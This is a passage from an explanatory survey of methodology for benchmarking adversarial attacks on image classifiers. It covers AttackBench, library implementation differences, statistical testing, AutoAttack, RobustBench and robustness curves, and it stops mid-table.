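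AttackBench's timings show a similar effect. BIM from the Foolbox library took 692 seconds and PGD from the AdvLib library took 282 seconds, with nearly the same number of passes. When the benchmark processed one image at a time, they took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds, so the gap came from how the programs handled batches of images. AdvLib is the only library in the benchmark that lets each image in a batch have its own ε.

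How an attack divides its computation between runs can also affect its strength. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran an earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps, which took about as much computation as sAA. It was significantly stronger than sAA on 8 of the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and level with it on 4. Two separate runs of 10,000 steps each used slightly less computation than the single long run and beat it on 9 of the 13.

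### How AttackBench runs an attack

AttackBench tests attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet classifiers. One classifier in each group has no defence, and the CIFAR-10 group includes a k-WTA network, whose gradients mislead an attacker. The benchmark uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images, and every attack is untargeted.

A small program called a wrapper sits between the attack and the classifier. It passes images and results between them unchanged and counts the forward and backward passes for each image. Once an image has used its 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero for it. The attack can then keep running without an error but can't make any more progress on that image. Because the wrapper enforces the limit, the benchmark never has to edit the attack's own code and risk introducing new mistakes.

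The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example the attack finds at any point, in case the program returns a worse one from its last step. AttackBench therefore scores the saved example, which may be better than the one an ordinary user of the same program would receive.

AttackBench compares attacks by distance, so a fixed-budget attack such as PGD needs an extra search for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. The benchmark runs the attack at ten values of ε and shortens each run so that all ten fit within the 2,000 queries. Each run therefore has only 100 steps, because a step uses one forward and one backward pass. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at one brightness level and doubles ε until the attack succeeds, or halves it until the attack fails. It then uses the remaining runs for a binary search. For example, if the smallest successful ε is 5.3 levels, the attack fails at 1, 2 and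 4 and succeeds at 8. The other six runs narrow the range from 4 levels to 1/16 of a level.

All attacks use their program's default settings, with one main exception. Most versions of Carlini-Wagner run for 10,000 steps at each value of c by default, so the benchmark shortens them to fit within the limit. The benchmark therefore measures how well the attack performs on a small budget, not what it can achieve with the computation its inventors used.

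### The optimality score

To rank the attacks, AttackBench compares each one with the best result that any attack in the benchmark found for the same image. It draws a robustness curve for each attack, which plots the robust accuracy that the attack leaves against the perturbation budget. A stronger attack pushes the curve down sooner, so the area under it is smaller. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, write the score as

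score = (c · ε₀ − area for this attack) / (c · ε₀ − area for the best of all attacks).

Here c is the classifier's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best of all attacks breaks every image. Both areas are measured over budgets from 0 to ε₀. A score of 1 means no other attack found a closer adversarial example for any image, and a score of 0 means the attack broke no images within this range.

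Suppose a classifier labels three images correctly, so c is 1, and two attacks find adversarial examples at the distances below. The best of both attacks breaks the last image at a distance of 3, so ε₀ is 3. Each image stays correctly classified until the budget reaches its distance, so it adds that distance, capped at 3, to a sum. The area is this sum divided by the number of images.

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area from 0 to 3 | Score |
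|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | (1 + 1.5 + 3)/3 = 1.833 | 1.167/1.333 = 0.875 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2 | 1/1.333 = 0.75 |
| Best of both | 1 | 1 | 3 | (1 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.667 | 1 |

Attack A gets the higher score although it needed a change of 4 on the third image. Its score would be the same if it had failed on that image, because successes that need a change larger than ε₀ don't count.

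The ranking can depend on a single hard-to-break image. If we add a fourth image that both attacks break at a distance of 30, ε₀ becomes 30 and A's distance of 4 counts in full. The scores become 83.5/85 = 0.982 for A and 84/85 = 0.988 for B, so B now ranks above A. The extra image also pushes both scores close to 1, although the attacks differ as much as before on the first three images. Small differences between high scores should therefore be interpreted with caution.

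The scores also depend on which other attacks are in the benchmark. If a third attack breaks the original three images at distances of 1, 1 and 2, A's score drops from 0.875 to 0.75 and B's from 0.75 to 0.5. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of attacks. The benchmark recalculates its leaderboard whenever a new attack finds a closer adversarial example.

### Which attacks lead

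AttackBench covers 102 implementations of about 20 gradient attacks, from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. It averages each implementation's score over the classifiers for a dataset. The table shows the top implementations. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack from 2021. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first |
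|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD |

Only σ-zero, an ℓ0 attack, has a large lead, but the benchmark includes just six ℓ0 implementations, compared with 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. The six don't include sPGD or Sparse-RS, which were both far stronger than σ-zero at a fixed pixel budget on the RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10.

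APGD does well under three norms, although it was designed for a fixed ε and has to split its queries among ten values of ε. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so step length doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size.

AttackBench reports a total of 815 experiments, but its breakdown adds up to 650. Running 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 classifiers makes 510 experiments, and running 35 on four ImageNet classifiers makes another 140. Either total is worth checking against the released results before citing it.

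Giving every attack the same limit is suitable for ranking algorithms, but it can waste computation when testing a defence. Scionis and colleagues combine several attacks and find that some contribute nearly everything they can in their first 100 or 200 queries. Giving these attacks the full 1,000 queries allowed per attack would take computation away from attacks that could still improve.

### The same attack in different libraries

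An attack's score can depend more on its implementation than on the algorithm. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues found that the original APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, scored about 26%. On one adversarially trained network, the original scored 97% and the ART version 3%.

Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, which is five by default in ART's version and one in the original. The extra starts use up queries at the first few values of ε, so the attack reaches the query limit before it can try smaller values. The low score is therefore specific to this setting and limit, and five starts could be better than one with far more queries.

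APGD's results on ImageNet also vary between programs, though the reason is less certain. AdvLib's version scored 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97% under ℓ∞, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. The loss may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions scored almost the same on most of the CIFAR-10 networks, and Croce and Hein had found that the choice of loss hardly mattered under ℓ2.

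Some attack implementations waste queries by computing the gradients of two logits separately and then subtracting them. Computing the gradient of the difference gives the same result with one backward pass instead of two. Cinà and colleagues found the two-pass method in versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner, which therefore complete fewer steps under a fixed query limit.

Other programs crashed. The original code for BB, an attack that follows the decision boundary, stops with an error unless the classifier mislabels every image in the batch at the start. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN and Torchattacks' version of DeepFool can both crash by trying to read past the end of a list.

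A program can also fail without crashing. Under ℓ2, Torchattacks' APGD stopped after one forward pass and no backward passes on all five CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, about the share of images that such a network mislabels without any attack. Yet the detailed results give it scores of 56% to 71%, although the formula gives 0 to an attack that changes nothing. The benchmark must therefore score failed attacks in some way that the formula doesn't show, and its published scores are safe to use only alongside the success rates. The algorithm itself isn't at fault, because the ℓ∞ version scored 98.5%, about the same as the original, when the benchmark ran it on one image at a time.

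### Torchattacks' default settings

Torchattacks' default settings for SPSA, Square, OnePixel and Pixle use far fewer queries than the settings in the original papers. The table compares the two. The query totals for SPSA and OnePixel are calculated from the numbers of steps and samples.

| Attack | Torchattacks default | Most queries per image | Original paper | Most queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
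| SPSA | 1 step of 128 estimates | 256 | up to 100 steps of 8,192 estimates | about 1.6 million |
| Square | first square covers 80% of the image | 5,000 | first square covers 1.25% to 40% (tests on ResNet-50) | 10,000 |
| OnePixel | 10 candidates, 10 generations | about 110 | 400 candidates, up to 100 generations | about 40,000 |
| Pixle | patches 2 to 10 pixels wide and high, 20 rounds of 10 | 200 | 3 × 3 patches, 100 rounds of 50 | 5,000 |

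Square's default is the closest to the original, while SPSA's can't use its whole perturbation budget. By default, SPSA takes a single step with the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves each value by roughly the learning rate. That rate is 0.01 here, so no value moves by much more than 2.6 brightness levels, even if the user allows 8. The documentation is also inconsistent about the budget. The code sets ε to 0.3, but the description gives the default as 8/255, about a tenth of that. A user who raises the number of steps without setting ε may therefore run an attack with a budget of 76 levels and report a budget of 8.

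OnePixel's default run tries about 110 changes, so on a CIFAR-10 image it can test at most 11% of the 1,024 pixel positions, each with only one or a few colours. Its failure is therefore little evidence that no single-pixel change would work. Pixle's default patches move between four and 100 pixels each, so a successful attack can easily exceed a budget of 20 pixels.

The original Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the best c on each image, but Torchattacks leaves out this search to save time and uses c = 1 for every image. According to its documentation, the default c makes adversarial examples hard to find and users should choose a higher value "like 1", but the default is already 1. On one robust CIFAR-10 network in AttackBench, Torchattacks' version scored 44.8% under ℓ2, compared with 81.3% for AdvLib's and 95.2% for a third library's.

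A researcher who compares a new attack with these defaults could make almost any method look good. It is fairer to use each older attack's published settings, or to tune all the attacks with the same effort on images outside the final test. The name "OnePixel" alone could mean 110 queries or 40,000, but "OnePixel, Torchattacks 3.5.1, 400 candidates, 100 generations" gives enough detail for someone else to run the attack.

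### Equal access for black-box attacks

AttackBench covers only attacks that use gradients, so all its attacks have the same access to the model. Black-box attacks differ much more in what they need. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 of them and classified each by four properties:

- whether the attacker can query the target before making the final attempt
- whether the target returns all its scores, only the highest few, or just a label
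- how closely the attacker's own data match the data that trained the target
- how much of this data the attacker has.

They also consider whether the attacker can get a ready-made model to use as a surrogate.

The survey found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had less access. For example, a new attack might use both queries and a surrogate model, while the older ones use only queries. If the new attack does better, the surrogate may be the reason. Suya and colleagues tested this by adding surrogate models to an older attack that had done worse in one such comparison. The result overturned the paper's claim that the new attack was better.

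More access doesn't guarantee a stronger attack if few researchers have worked on attacks that use it. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to targets that return only their top few scores. Their attack was the best so far for this setting, but it still did worse than attacks that see only the label. An attacker who gets the top scores also gets the label and could run a label-only attack, so the weak result reflects the available methods rather than what the scores make possible.

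Researchers usually compare transfer attacks at an equal number of steps, but some attacks need much more computation per step than others. Admix computes 15 gradients per step and MI-FGSM computes one, so ten steps of Admix take about as much work as 150 steps of MI-FGSM. Suya and colleagues recommend equal running time instead, since a real attacker would want the highest success rate in the time available. In their tests, some attacks could then run for more steps and succeeded more often. But running time also depends on how efficient the code is, as AttackBench's timings show, so all the attacks should run on the same hardware and in the same framework.

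An attack with different access to the model can still be a useful reference. *RLGPA* (2026) proposes a sparse attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, and ranks it against other attacks of that kind. It also plots results for PGD₀ and σ-zero, which use gradients, but leaves them out of its claims about query efficiency. The query limit can change the ranking too. In one of the paper's targeted tests, the new attack was weaker than the older SparseEvo at half the query limit and clearly stronger at the full limit.

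BlackboxBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, reduces differences in code by building all its attacks from shared parts. For attacks that query the target, these parts choose a starting point, send the query, propose a change and decide whether to accept it. The benchmark includes 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations, each of which tests one attack on one model, with one dataset and one group of settings. The leading attacks were:

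| Access | Leading attack |
|---|---|
| Label only | CISA |
| Class scores | MCG |
| Surrogate only, untargeted | SIA |
| Surrogate only, targeted | Bayesian Attack |

The ranking for class scores mixes two threat models by the standard of Suya and colleagues, because MCG uses a surrogate model as well as the scores, while Square uses only the scores. MCG's lead therefore doesn't show that its search would beat Square's without the surrogate.

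### Averages that leave out failures

Averaging queries over successful attacks only can make the better attack look worse, as the earlier comparison between Square and SimBA showed. Suppose two attacks each try the same ten images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A breaks five easy images with 100 queries each and fails on the rest. Attack B breaks the same five with 80 queries each, breaks four harder ones with 2,000 each, and fails on the last. B averages about 933 queries per success and A averages 100, even though B breaks more images and uses fewer queries on the five that both break.

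| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Average queries over its own successes | 100 | 933 |
| Average queries over images that both broke | 100 | 80 |
| Average queries over all images, with failures counted as 10,000 | 5,050 | 1,840 |

Attack B is at least as good on every image, but its average over successes is nine times as high. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a similar case, in which its label-only attack, DPAttack, sometimes averaged more queries on ImageNet than the rival attack BouT. The paper attributes this to hard images that DPAttack broke after many queries. BouT failed on those images, so they were not counted in its average.

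The other two averages in the table also have weaknesses. An average over the images that both attacks broke leaves out the hard images, where the attacks may differ most. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries makes the average depend on the query limit. With a limit of 2,000, the averages would be 1,050 and 1,040.

A curve of success rate against the number of queries avoids these problems, since failed images never count as successes. It can also show the query limit at which one attack overtakes another, which a single average would hide. DPAttack, for example, uses about 15 queries on an ordinary model, or 25 on a robust one, to choose a setting for each image before the main search begins. Its success rate therefore drops when the limit is below about 20 queries, although it does well with more.

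### Testing a small difference

Even in a fair comparison, a small difference in success rates may be due to chance. Suppose we run two attacks on the same 1,000 images. Both succeed on 500 of them, only the first succeeds on another 12, and only the second succeeds on another 3. The success rates are 51.2% and 50.3%.

If the attacks had used two separate samples of images, the difference of 0.9 percentage points would mean little, because its standard error would be about 2.2 points. But they used the same images, and the 985 on which they agree don't help to decide which is stronger. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, looks only at the other 15. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these images would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The chance of 3 or fewer heads in 15 tosses is

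(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 576/32,768 = 0.0176.

Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction gives p = 0.035, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time if neither attack were stronger. A split of 10 to 5 would give p = 0.30, which is no evidence of a difference.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* used this test to compare GRS with sAA and showed that the size of a difference doesn't determine whether it is significant. Each test below used 1,000 ImageNet images.

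| Network and pixel budget | Robust accuracy, sAA | Robust accuracy, GRS | Broken only by GRS | Broken only by sAA | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, k = 100 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0 | 6 | yes (p = 0.03) |
| Robust ResNet-50, k = 20 | 19.1% | 20.3% | 22 | 34 | no |

The second difference is twice as large, but it comes from 56 images on which only one of the two attacks succeeded, and each attack succeeded on a good share of them. The first test had six such images, and sAA succeeded on all of them.

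The test can produce false positives when researchers make many comparisons. With a threshold of 5%, comparing two equally strong attacks on 18 models would produce about one significant result by chance. GRS and sAA differed significantly in 9 of 18 settings, far more than chance would explain, but any one of the nine could still be a false positive.

McNemar's test also treats each attack's result as fixed, although a random search may break different images when rerun. Over three runs on ImageNet with 50 pixels, robust accuracy under GRS had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the network. Measuring this variation requires repeating the attack with new random numbers.

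Two attacks can also be equally strong but break different images. Over the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, GRS and its earlier version each broke 256 images that the other missed. McNemar's test so shows no difference between them, but replacing one with the other would change the result for 512 images.

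## From many attacks to one robustness figure

Two similarly strong attacks can break different images, so an evaluator who runs both has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly. Attack A breaks images 1 to 5, and attack B, with the same norm and budget, breaks images 4 to 7. Robust accuracy is 50% under A and 60% under B, for an average of 55%. But together the attacks break seven of the ten images, so worst-case robust accuracy is 30%.

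The next table shows what happens to each figure when the evaluator adds a third attack, C, that breaks nothing.

| Way of combining the results | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Average over attacks | 55% | 70% |
| Strongest single attack | 50% | 50% |
| Worst case for each image | 30% | 30% |

Adding a useless attack raises the average by 15 points, although the classifier hasn't changed. The worst case cannot rise when the evaluator adds attacks, and it is the only one of the three that fits the definition of robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues list averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark of attacks and defences.

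The worst case is meaningful only if every attack uses the same threat model. It can also be misleading when a classifier makes random choices, because extra attacks can succeed by luck. For such models, Croce and Hein run the classifier five times on the altered images and count, for each image, the attack that did best on average.

### An average gain over twelve attacks

In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) present FDT, a transformer that splits an image into patches and fully processes only some of them in each layer, loosely imitating the way human eyes fixate on parts of a scene. They trained it on 100 ImageNet classes without adversarial examples and compared it with DeiT-S, a standard transformer of about the same size. They report that FDT improved robustness to adversarial attacks by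 an average of 27%.

That figure is a relative gain. Average accuracy rose seven percentage points, from 26.3% to 33.3%. The average covers 13 tests: 12 attacks from Torchattacks and one with random noise. The table shows six of the 13. One FDT column is for a version set to process half of the patches, and the other is for a version set to process all of them.

| Test | Budget | Steps | DeiT-S | FDT, half | FDT, all |
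|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | standard deviation 0.1 | – | 74.8% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | no limit | 50 | 67.4% | 75.8% | 72.2% |
| FGSM | ε = 8/255 | 1 | 40.7% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | ε = 8/255 | 10 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 7.1% |
| MI-FGSM | ε = 8/255 | 10 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| PGD | ε = 0.1 | 5 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Average of all 13 | mixed | 1 to 50 | 26.3% | 33.3% | 32.5% |

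The tests in this average have little in common. Most use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but PGD has about three times as much, another attack has an ℓ2 budget of 1, and Carlini-Wagner has no limit. An attacker with no limit can fool any classifier, so the 75.8% under Carlini-Wagner shows only that the attack was too weak when run for 50 steps with c = 1 and no search for a better c. PGD takes five steps of two brightness levels, so after its random start it can move a pixel value by at most ten levels, although the budget is 25.5 levels. Noise isn't an attack, but including it doesn't make FDT look better. Without it, the averages would be 22.3% and 29.7%, a relative gain of 33%.

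MI-FGSM alone reduces accuracy at 8/255 to 0.9% for DeiT-S and 3.1% for the half-patch FDT, so their worst-case accuracy at that budget can't be higher than these figures. FDT did better than DeiT-S under all 12 attacks, which is some evidence that it is harder to attack. But neither network is robust, and their worst-case accuracies at 8/255 differ by at most about three points.

An average can also reverse a comparison. The version of FDT that processes every patch averages 6.2 points higher than DeiT-S, but it does slightly worse under both versions of APGD. Most of its advantage comes from attacks that take one or very few steps.

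FDT also shows signs of gradient masking. It compares two numbers for each patch to decide whether to process it, and this yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient. Akkaya and colleagues trained the network with a smooth substitute for the decision but attacked it without one, so the attacks' gradients leave out how changing a pixel affects which patches the network selects. On the version with the highest average (45.9%), which is set to process only a fifth of the patches, a one-step attack with a random start left 32.0% accuracy, while ten steps of BIM with the same ε left 41.5%. A one-step attack that beats a many-step one is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. The 12 attacks include no black-box attack, which would be a useful check, and no adaptive attack, which could use the smooth substitute on the backward pass, as BPDA does.

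### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is the most widely used ensemble that reports the worst case. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square, for 5,000 queries.

The nine classes are those with the highest scores on the original image, excluding the true class. Each attack runs only on the images that no earlier attack has broken. The order of the attacks changes the amount of computation but, apart from random variation, not the final figure, since an image counts as broken whichever attack breaks it. The first attack needs the least computation, and the easy images it breaks never reach the others. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes and found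 that AutoAttack used an average of 195 per image on a network that it broke completely, and 7,566 on one that kept 77.1% accuracy.

The evaluator doesn't have to choose a step size or any other setting, because Croce and Hein wanted a test that a defence's inventors couldn't weaken with poor settings. They targeted nine classes partly to save computation, since an untargeted FAB step needs a gradient for every class, and ImageNet has 1,000. Targeting also made the attacks stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD with DLR left lower accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases, even though the untargeted version had five random starts.

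Combining different kinds of attack protects an evaluation against the failure of any one of them. The table shows the accuracy of five defences under each attack in Croce and Hein's tests. Each defence except k-WTA is named after the first author of the paper that proposed it.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
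| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Wang, CIFAR-10 | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| k-WTA, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Jang, MNIST | 94.1% | 93.6% | 94.7% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Averaging the results of the four attacks would give Pang's network a robust accuracy of 31%, although targeted APGD broke every image. On Wang's network, the four attacks together lowered accuracy almost two points further than the best single attack, because they broke different images.

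The ensemble includes Square for networks like the last two because Square doesn't use gradients. On k-WTA, FAB broke none of the images the network had labelled correctly, while Square did better than either version of APGD. Square was also the strongest attack, or tied for the strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it usually has almost no effect on the final figure.

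Targeted APGD was the most reliable of the four attacks. On every network, it came within 12 points of the best attack. The largest gaps for the others were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks that don't make random choices. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of 48 of them below what the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. On the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a PGD attack with 180 restarts.

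These figures are still upper bounds, and their distance from the true robust accuracy is usually unknown. For one MNIST network, however, the inventors had also proved a lower bound of 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a 0.64-point range. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but an adaptive attack may still reduce accuracy much further. Sparse-AutoAttack applies the same worst-case rule to attacks that can change only a limited number of pixels.

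### RobustBench

RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, ranks classifiers by the accuracy they keep under AutoAttack. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random choices or optimisation loops, and requires each entry to have a publicly available paper. Submitters must also share the trained network with the maintainers, who run the evaluation. An entry without a shared network can appear temporarily if its submitters have run AutoAttack, but the maintainers mark it as unverified and may later remove it.

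Each leaderboard uses a single budget, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues took the budgets from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that perturbing an image wouldn't change its true label.

Because AutoAttack is a fixed test, researchers may end up designing defences that stop it without being robust. RobustBench has two safeguards against this. The first is a warning that appears whenever Square lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which suggests that the gradients are misleading. In 2021, k-WTA was the only entry with this warning. The second is a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached, including adaptive attacks that other researchers submit.

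Accuracies on the leaderboard have risen. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests kept 59.5% accuracy at 8/255. The top entry is 71.07% in a copy of the table that Carlini used around 2024 in a test for language models. For the top two networks in that copy, the lowest known accuracy is the same as the AutoAttack accuracy, so no submitted attack had improved on AutoAttack for either. Both networks had trained on an extra 50 million synthetic images. The leaderboard marks entries that use extra data because extra data makes comparisons between training methods less fair.

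RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks had six entries in 2021 and at least 24 by February 2025. The range of threat models has hardly grown, however. Croce and colleagues had considered adding sparse changes, but in July 2026 Scionis and colleagues described RobustBench as covering only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, each at a fixed budget. RobustBench also has leaderboards for ordinary image damage such as blur. According to its project notes, the maintainers removed an unnecessary resizing step from the ImageNet tests for such damage in May 2022, which swapped the top two entries.

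### How much the ranking depends on the attack

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list results for 17 ImageNet networks from RobustBench under both AutoAttack and a 100-step PGD attack, all on the same 1,000 images at ε = 4/255. Four of the networks show both places where the order changes.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
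|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2024 (WideResNet-50-2) | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz (Swin-L) | 79.6% | 58.9% | 55.5% |
| Singh (ViT-B with convolutional stem) | 76.8% | 57.9% | 56.0% |

Chen2024 is 2.4 points more accurate than XCiT-S12 under PGD but 0.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack, the stronger attack, lowers Chen2024's accuracy by 6.0 points, the largest drop among the 17 networks, and XCiT-S12's by only 2.9. Using PGD alone would therefore have overestimated Chen2024's robustness by at least twice as much as XCiT-S12's.

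The 0.7-point difference is too small to show that XCiT-S12 is the more robust of the two, since it amounts to a net difference of seven images out of 1,000. If the two networks had different outcomes on 200 of the images, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 14. The six-point drop for Chen2024 is much more certain, because both attacks used the same network and images, and AutoAttack succeeded on at least 60 images where PGD had failed.

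These two pairs are exceptions. Across all 17 networks, the rank correlation between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is 0.994. For adversarially trained networks with usable gradients, a reasonably long PGD attack gives almost the same ranking as AutoAttack, although it overestimates robust accuracy by three points on average. The exceptions matter most when choosing between two networks with similar figures.

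### The case against a single budget

Even with a perfect attack, the ranking of models would depend on the perturbation budget ε, because a model that leads at one budget may trail at another. Scionis and colleagues argue that evaluators should report the whole robustness curve, which plots accuracy against ε, rather than a single point on it.

In this example, two models, P and Q, label the same five images correctly. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ change, in brightness levels, that fools each model on each image. The last row shows the larger of the two distances for each image.

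| Model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 12.4 |
| Larger of the two | 9 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 14.8 |

At a budget of 8 levels, P has 100% robust accuracy and Q has 60%. At 11 levels, P has 0% and Q still has 60%. A leaderboard with ε = 8/255 would rank P first without showing that it fails completely at a slightly larger budget.

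Scionis and colleagues summarise a model's curve in one number, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They compare the model with an imaginary defence that is as hard to fool on each image as the model in the pool that resisted best on that image. The DOI is the area under the model's curve divided by the area under the imaginary defence's curve. A score of 100% means that no other model in the pool did better on any image.

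As in AttackBench, the area under a curve is an average distance. In the example, P's score is 9.2/14.8 = 62% and Q's is 12.4/14.8 = 84%. Adding a third model to the pool could lower both scores but not change their order, because every model's average distance is divided by the same number.

The DOI therefore averages over budgets with equal weight, up to the largest distance at which the imaginary defence still labels an image correctly. Surviving changes of 20 and 24 levels raises Q's score, but P is still the better choice for protection against changes of up to 8 levels.

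### Building an ensemble under a query limit

AutoAttack would need a separate run at every perturbation budget to draw a curve of robust accuracy against budget, while a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run. Scionis and colleagues therefore combine minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN and σ-zero, and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds for each image.

They also built APGDmin, a minimum-norm version of APGD for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Instead of starting again at each ε, it adjusts the budget during a single run:

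1. Estimate the distance to the decision boundary from the margin and its gradient, and use this as the first budget.
2. Take an ordinary APGD step within the current budget.
3. If the label is wrong, shrink the budget towards the smallest successful change so far. Otherwise, enlarge it.
4. Scale the step size with the budget, and change the budget by less as the run goes on.
5. At the checkpoints, halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example found so far.

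Each attack can run in its ordinary form or target one of nine wrong classes, and most can also start from five random points. Running every version would take too much computation, so a greedy procedure sets how many queries each one gets. It starts with no attacks. At each stage, it gives an attack more queries, in multiples of 100 and up to 1,000 per run, making whichever change most improves AttackBench's optimality score per added query.

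Suppose that 100 queries of attack A would raise the score by 40 points and 100 queries of B would raise it by 30. The procedure picks A first. If B succeeds on mostly the same images as A, it may now add only 5 points, while 200 queries of a weaker attack, C, may add 16. C now adds 0.08 points per query and B only 0.05, so the procedure picks C next. The procedure therefore favours attacks that succeed on different images. It doesn't guarantee the best ensemble, because it never takes back queries it has assigned.

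Scionis and colleagues stopped the procedure at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward and backward pass as one. The smallest ℓ∞ ensemble uses 2,400 of its 4,000 queries for APGDmin with the DLR loss, 800 for APGDmin with cross-entropy and 800 for FMN. An evaluator can start with the smallest ensemble and later extend the same run to a larger one.

### What the curves showed

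The tests covered 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten values of ε to see how much the choice matters. As ε changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

Some of this movement is expected. At a tiny budget, the ranking is nearly the same as the ranking by ordinary accuracy, and at a very large budget, most models have robust accuracy close to zero, so small differences decide the order. But the order of strong models also changes when they are ranked by the DOI instead of robust accuracy at the usual ε, as two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks show.

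| Norm | Network | Robust accuracy at the usual ε | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Cui | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ∞ | Gowal | 66.7% | 87.7% |
| ℓ2 | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 70.3% | 59.5% |
| ℓ2 | Trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 58.9% | 60.4% |

Gowal's network has the highest DOI of all 20 under ℓ∞, although Cui's is slightly ahead at 8/255. Under ℓ2, the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks leads by 11 points at a budget of 0.5, but the curves cross at a larger budget and the other network has a slightly higher DOI.

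The choice of norm matters even more. Gowal's network ranks first under ℓ∞ but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2, which a curve for a single norm would not show. On ImageNet, however, the same three networks rank near the top under all four norms.

Scionis and colleagues also checked whether their ensembles are as strong as AutoAttack. They built the ensembles using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. The table compares the attacks on those 13 models at AutoAttack's usual budgets. A positive number means the new ensemble was stronger, leaving the models with lower accuracy than AutoAttack did.

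| Norm | Average advantage with 4,000 queries | Average advantage with 12,000 queries | AutoAttack's average queries per image, by model |
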